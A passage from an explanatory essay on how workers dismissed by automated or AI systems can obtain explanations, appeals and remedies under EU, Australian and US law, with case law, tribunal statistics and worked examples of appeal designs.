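Access to the data lets the assistant see the wrong time, but she also needs to know how much it affected the decision. The leading ruling on this is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), from the Court of Justice of the European Union. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because Dun & Bradstreet, a credit-rating firm, had used an automated assessment to conclude that she couldn't afford it. The firm told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". The score it showed her indicated very good credit, contradicting the assessment behind the refusal.

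The court held that a person subject to an automated decision can require an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. A complex formula or a description of every step doesn't satisfy this, because neither would be concise and intelligible. An expert in the case had wanted her to receive the formula, her value on each factor, and other people's scores for comparison. The court didn't require that much mathematical detail, but it did require the firm to be more open than it had been. It suggested that telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be enough.

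Under the attendance rule, such an explanation takes one sentence: "If the clock had recorded you at or before nine on the second date, the system would not have recommended dismissal." This kind of explanation is even more useful with a composite score. After the assistant moved to quiet weekday mornings, she scored 68.5 against a threshold of 70. Suppose deleting the false late arrival raises her punctuality mark from 60 to 65. Punctuality makes up 30% of the score, so her total rises by 1.5 points to 70, and the program no longer flags her. Without that explanation, she might have spent the hearing arguing about her sales.

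However, an explanation of the logic won't reveal that the clock was wrong. The court treated the right to check the accuracy of one's data as a separate part of Article 15, so a worker should ask for both the explanation and the records. If the employer claims either contains trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the disputed material to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the worker may see. A government can't exempt all trade secrets in advance.

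The ruling is of limited use to workers because it concerns solely automated decisions. An employer can resist by showing that a manager took a meaningful part in the dismissal. The process is also slow. An Austrian court found in October 2019 that the firm had broken the law, but the customer had to wait until February 2025 for the Court of Justice to explain what they could demand.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act fills part of the first gap. Under AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, a person can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of an employer's decision based on the output of a high-risk AI system, if the decision seriously affects her and she believes it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. She has this right even if a manager signed the decision. The employer must explain the AI's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The assistant would learn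 that the AI counted the late arrivals and recommended dismissal, and that the manager relied on the count.

But the article includes no hearing, deadline or power to reverse the decision, and it applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right. AlgoSoc, a research group, expects its practical effect to be limited for that reason. The European consumers' organisation BEUC argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that the explanations must let people challenge a decision effectively. That reading is sensible but goes beyond the article's words.

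It is also unclear when workers can start to use the right to an explanation. The original start date was 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*. The law that amended the Act in July did not change the article's wording, but it postponed the high-risk duties for employment to December 2027, and an employer could argue that the right does not apply until then.

### A hearing before someone new

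At the hearing, the shop assistant should be able to say "I was there at 8.58" to someone who can look up the till log, ask the colleague about the power cut, and postpone the decision until the answers arrive. The manager who approved the dismissal is a poor choice to hear the appeal, because she would have to admit her own mistake. In the 40-person shop, the worker appeals to the owner. Lyft, the ride-hailing company, told Documented for *New Report Reveals Uber and Lyft's 'Unfair' Driver Deactivation Practices* that when a driver asks for a review, another member of its safety team examines the evidence and decides.

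A new person looking only at the old file would confirm the mistake because the log still shows 9.07, and so would the same AI, however many times the shop ran it on that log. The person hearing the appeal should start with whatever the worker disputes and look for a source that doesn't depend on the disputed record.

Article 11 of the European Union's Platform Work Directive covers much of this process for platform workers. The platform must explain any decision that an automated system made or supported, and provide a contact person with the competence, training and authority to discuss the facts. If it restricts, suspends or closes an account, it must give written reasons no later than the day the decision takes effect. The worker, or in some countries a representative, can then request a review. The platform must send a precise, substantiated written reply within two weeks.

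| | EU directive, Article 11 | Australian Code |
|---|---|---|
| Warning first | Not required | Generally required |
| Chance to answer before the decision | Left to national law | Required, except for serious misconduct |
| Written reasons | By the day the decision takes effect | In the preliminary and final notices |
| Time limit for the company | Two weeks to answer a request for review | "Reasonable" time |
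| Review by someone new | Not required | Not required, but the worker can go to the tribunal |
| Pay in the meantime | Not required | Not required |

Under the directive, a platform's deadline for correcting a decision can pass before its deadline for answering the worker's request for a review. The platform must correct a decision that infringes the worker's rights within two weeks of making it, but has two weeks from the request to answer. If it closes a courier's account on 1 June and she requests a review on 10 June, it has until 24 June to answer her, but should have corrected any infringement by 15 June. National laws could solve this by counting both periods from the request and setting a short limit on how long a worker may wait to make one.

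The duty to correct also applies only when a decision infringes a worker's rights, and a factual mistake doesn't always do that. A courier wrongly recorded as late has a good argument, since the GDPR requires personal data to be accurate. But a courier whose manager judged accurate facts too harshly may have to rely on national dismissal law. Article 11 excludes workers who count as "business users" under an earlier EU regulation on online platforms, which could include some self-employed workers. That regulation has its own rules on reasons and complaints.

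The directive gives workers stronger protection if the dispute goes further. Workers must have access to timely and impartial dispute resolution even after their contract has ended, and courts must be able to order a platform to disclose evidence. If a platform appears to have dismissed someone for using these rights, the platform has to prove that it had another reason.

### Restoring the job, the pay and the record

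If the assistant wins, the shop should give her back her job and the wages she lost. It also has to delete the false late arrival, or her next late arrival will count as the third again. If the AI manager is an agent with a memory, someone should check its notes too, because an entry such as "dismissed for repeated lateness" could influence how it treats her later. The shop should then re-examine the records of everyone who clocked in that morning, including colleagues who didn't complain.

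Under Australia's Code, a platform that restores a worker's account must also restore the worker's data and give them a ranking no lower than before. This matters to drivers whose ranking affects which jobs they are offered. Under Article 11 of the EU directive, a platform that can't correct a decision that infringed a worker's rights must offer compensation instead. Article 18 gives workers a broader right to redress, including adequate compensation, when a platform infringes their rights under the directive.

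The Australian Government (2024) says the remedies for unfair deactivation have "an emphasis on reactivation". The Fair Work Commission's *Shahid Mansoor v Rasier Pacific Pty Ltd* (2025) ordered Uber's Australian company to reactivate the worker and pay lost earnings. The Commission's *Sajid Saleem Warraich v Rasier Pacific Pty Ltd Trading AS Uber* (2025) ordered reactivation because the company had not followed the Code. But workers don't always win. Fair Work Mate's *the Applicant v Rasier Pacific Pty Ltd* (2026) summarises a case in which the Commission first found that Uber had followed the Code before removing a driver over four complaints. That decision later came before the Commission's appeal bench.

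Even workers who win their appeals can wait months for a decision. Uber Eats ended delivery worker Zeeshan Aslam Khan's access on 29 July 2025, and he applied to the Fair Work Commission three days later. The commission ruled in 2026, so he was without the work for at least five months. According to Fair Work Mate (2026), the commission found that he had received too little information about the complaints against him, and ordered the company to restore his access and pay him for the lost time.

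A worker who gets an account back may still not recover lost pay. Another Uber Eats worker, Tanzeel Ur Rehman, applied on 30 December 2025. The company did not contest that the deactivation was unfair, and it reactivated him on 20 February 2026, before the hearing. He still wanted his lost pay, but the Fair Work Commission explained that it can order lost pay only if it also makes another order about the deactivation. A platform that restores the account early can therefore argue that no other order is needed, so the Commission can't order lost pay. Legislators should allow back pay to be ordered on its own, so that a company can't reduce what it owes by restoring the account just before a hearing.

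### Places without a secure right of appeal

In the United States, a platform worker's right to an appeal depends largely on where she works. Seattle's ordinance, in force since January 2025, generally requires platforms to give 14 days' notice of a deactivation and to let the worker challenge it. It covers both temporary and permanent blocks. Uber and Instacart argued that the ordinance unconstitutionally compelled them to speak, but their argument failed, according to the Seattle Office of Labor Standards' *App-Based Worker Deactivation Rights Ordinance Stands Against a Challenge by Uber and Instacart*.

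Uber and Lyft had more success in New York City. Stephens (2026), in *Ride-hailing platforms block NYC’s new driver deactivation protections*, reports that they blocked a law against deactivating drivers without notice, after arguing that it removed their contractual power to dismiss drivers at any time. California's Proposition 22, which voters approved in 2020, requires an appeals process for drivers. According to Wallace (2026), in *USA*, a group representing about 20,000 app-based workers sued Uber in April 2026, alleging that it had never provided one. The claim is unproven, but it illustrates how a right to appeal can be of little use if the law doesn't specify what an appeal must include.

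The ILO has been working on an international standard. In June 2025, its annual conference of governments, employers and unions decided that the standard should be a binding convention with a recommendation attached, and left the final text for June 2026. The drafts included human review of automated decisions to suspend or deactivate an account. A convention adopted at the 2026 conference would bind only the countries that ratify it, and because ILO conventions normally take effect a year after the second ratification, no worker could rely on it before mid-2027.

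None of these platform rules covers the shop assistant. In Australia she could bring an ordinary unfair-dismissal claim, and in Europe national employment law would apply. In an American state with at-will employment, she would probably have an appeal only if her contract, her union's agreement or her employer's policy provided one.

### What appeal figures can show

Australia publishes the fullest figures, though they cover ordinary employees, not deactivated platform workers. The Fair Work Commission's *Report to the Fair Work Ombudsman Oct-Dec 2025* records 4,841 unfair-dismissal applications in three months. The Commission found 33 dismissals unfair and 17 fair in that period, so workers won 66% of the cases in which it ruled directly on fairness. They won half if the total includes the 16 claims that failed because the dismissal was a genuine redundancy or complied with a code for small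 businesses.

Neither figure describes the typical claim, because 4,030 cases ended without a decision. Many of these workers presumably received a settlement, while others gave up. Employers have a reason to settle the cases they expect to lose, which leaves the tribunal with claims that are harder for workers to win. The tribunal ordered reinstatement six times and compensation 24 times, so even workers who won seldom returned to their jobs. Cases that went to judgment took an average of 110.5 days. A cashier who earns $3,000 a month would have earned about $10,900 in that time.

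Seattle's labour office reports that 249 workers have asked it about the deactivation law since January 2025. It helped more than 30 get their accounts back, and made companies repeat the process correctly in more than 20 cases. The office can therefore get deactivations undone, but we can't tell from these figures how often workers win, because some of the 249 may only have wanted information.

A high reversal rate has at least three possible causes. Suppose three chains each hear 20 appeals and reverse 14 dismissals, or 70%. The first chain's AI makes so many mistakes that most of its dismissals would be reversed on review. The second chain's AI makes few mistakes, but its appeal panel is very good at finding them. In the third, only workers with evidence such as a till receipt or a video appeal, so nearly all the cases are strong. The first chain should probably stop using its AI, while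 the second may be the best of the three to work for.

A low reversal rate is just as ambiguous, since a panel that rejects every appeal will also have one. An employer should therefore publish the number of dismissals and appeals alongside the number of reversals, and record why each reversal happened. Ten reversals because of wrong clock times suggest that the equipment is faulty, while ten because of excuses nobody had heard suggest that managers aren't speaking to workers before dismissing them.

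### Why most wrongful dismissals may stand

In the example of 189 flags, the careful reviewer approved 131 dismissals, 50 of them wrongful. If 40% of those 50 people appeal and 70% of the appeals succeed, 14 of the 20 who appeal get their jobs back and 36 wrongful dismissals stand. The employer can truthfully say that 70% of wrongly dismissed workers who appeal are reinstated, even though 72% of all wrongly dismissed workers never get their jobs back.

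Most of the loss comes from the 30 people who never appeal. Some don't know they can, some have found another job, and some can't afford to wait. Paying workers until the appeal ends would help the last group. If that raised the share who appeal to 60%, there would be 30 appeals and 21 reversals.

The employer could instead have someone not involved in the decision review every dismissal, whether or not the worker asks. This might catch a smaller share of the mistakes, because a worker who has given up may not supply the missing fact. The table uses an assumed catch rate of 60%.

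| Arrangement | Wrongful dismissals reviewed | Undone | Left standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers must appeal, without pay | 20 | 14 | 36 |
| Workers must appeal, with pay | 30 | 21 | 29 |
| Someone new reviews every dismissal | 50 | 30 | 20 |

All these percentages are invented, but the comparison doesn't depend much on the last one. Automatic review does better than unpaid appeals as long as it catches more than 28% of the mistakes, since 28% of 50 is 14. Paying workers during an appeal also has a benefit that the table doesn't show, because a worker who wins after months without wages may already have lost her flat, and back pay won't get it back.

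### Cost and delay

Automatic review would cost the company relatively little. At six hours each and $40 an hour, reviewing 131 dismissals would cost about $31,000 a year, or roughly $3 for each of its 10,000 workers. Wages during the reviews could cost more. If all 131 people were paid $3,000 a month and sent home for a two-week review, their wages would come to about $180,000. But a worker facing dismissal for lateness can keep working until the review ends, so the company still gets work in return for her wages.

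Second reviewers also make mistakes. If they reinstated 10% of the 81 workers who deserved dismissal, about eight people would wrongly get their jobs back. That would harm their colleagues as well as the company, which is a reason to train the reviewers well and to let the company reopen a case if new evidence appears.

Delay is the more serious problem outside the company. Dynamic Business reports that claims of all kinds to Australia's tribunal rose from 40,190 in 2023–24 to 44,075 the next year, and that the tribunal projected 50,000 to 55,000 for 2025–26. In a message released by the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations, an official said this growth came "at a time of decreasing resources". A right to a tribunal hearing loses much of its value as the queue grows. Employers can shorten the queue by correcting their own mistakes, and with a two-week limit on internal appeals,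 the worker would at least learn early whether she needs to go further.

### Keeping a dangerous worker out during the appeal

Passengers and co-workers may be at risk if an accused worker stays on the job. Australia's Code therefore lets a platform suspend someone immediately for safety reasons, even before sending the preliminary notice, and complaints alone can be reasonable grounds. This protects the public, but the Code doesn't require the platform to pay the worker during the suspension, so an innocent driver loses income. Suspension on full or average pay would protect both the public and the driver.

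Uber objects mainly to which drivers the tribunal reinstates. *Uber claims gig worker laws are jeopardising passenger safety* (So, 2026) reports that after one tribunal decision the company took its concerns to the transport safety regulator in Victoria. Head Topics' *Uber appeals against order to reinstate driver after 16 misconduct allegations* reports that Uber thinks the tribunal demands proof that the alleged misconduct happened, when the Code requires only a reasonable belief that it did. Uber's evidence in that case included a passenger's photo that it says shows the driver doing 119 km/h in a 100 km/h zone.

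Sixteen complaints from unconnected passengers are evidence, even if nobody can prove any one of them, and a tribunal that ignored the pattern would put passengers at risk. But the pattern is weaker evidence if nobody has investigated the complaints properly. According to Information Age, Uber often doesn't seek further evidence or detailed statements from riders, partly to avoid retraumatising them. The reason is humane, but the practice leaves the tribunal with little to weigh against the driver's denial. A trained investigator could take one careful statement from each passenger, and an independent decision-maker could read it in full without passing on the passenger's name.

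Giving a driver full reasons can still conflict with protecting the person who complained. A driver who learns the date and place of an alleged assault can often work out who reported it, but without them he may be unable to show that he was elsewhere. The Australian government has moved to let platforms describe allegations of sexual harassment in general terms, which protects complainants but removes the detail that an innocent driver most needs. In such cases, the employer should have the independent decision-maker check trip records, messages and alibi evidence on the driver's behalf. An employer should still give the shop assistant the three clock times, because that case puts nobody in danger.

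### AI systems on both sides of an appeal

An AI could hear appeals at any hour, in the worker's own language, and compare the shop's clock with its till in seconds, whereas a manager may take a week to return a call. But Uber's chatbot in the Australian case couldn't tell the driver what people had accused him of. *Driven Out By AI*, a report by the campaign group Action Center on Race and the Economy, describes "chatbot hell" for deactivated drivers. And if the appeal system uses the same model and records as the AI manager, it will tend to repeat the same mistakes.

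A safer arrangement lets the AI grant an appeal but never reject one. If it finds that the clock was fast, it can restore the assistant's job that afternoon. If it finds no error, a person hears her case. Of the 20 appeals in the example, the AI might settle eight in the workers' favour and leave 12 for a manager, who would have more time for each. Some workers will learn what to write to get the AI to grant an appeal, so someone should check a sample of those it grants. Employers should exclude cases involving violence or other safety risks from this arrangement, because someone could be injured if a worker is wrongly reinstated.

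Workers already use AI to bring claims. Johnson Winter Slattery (2026), an Australian law firm, cites preliminary research by the tribunal suggesting that AI may have played a part in up to two in five dismissal-related claims. AI can help a cashier who can't afford a lawyer to set out her dates and evidence, but it can also produce pages of confident argument with no legal basis. Australasian Lawyer's *Federal Court dismisses Uber driver’s challenge to deactivation* (2026) reports that a driver's AI-assisted arguments failed to identify the kind of legal error the court needed to find. The shop assistant needs only the till record that puts her in the shop at 8.59 and a person with the authority to act on it.
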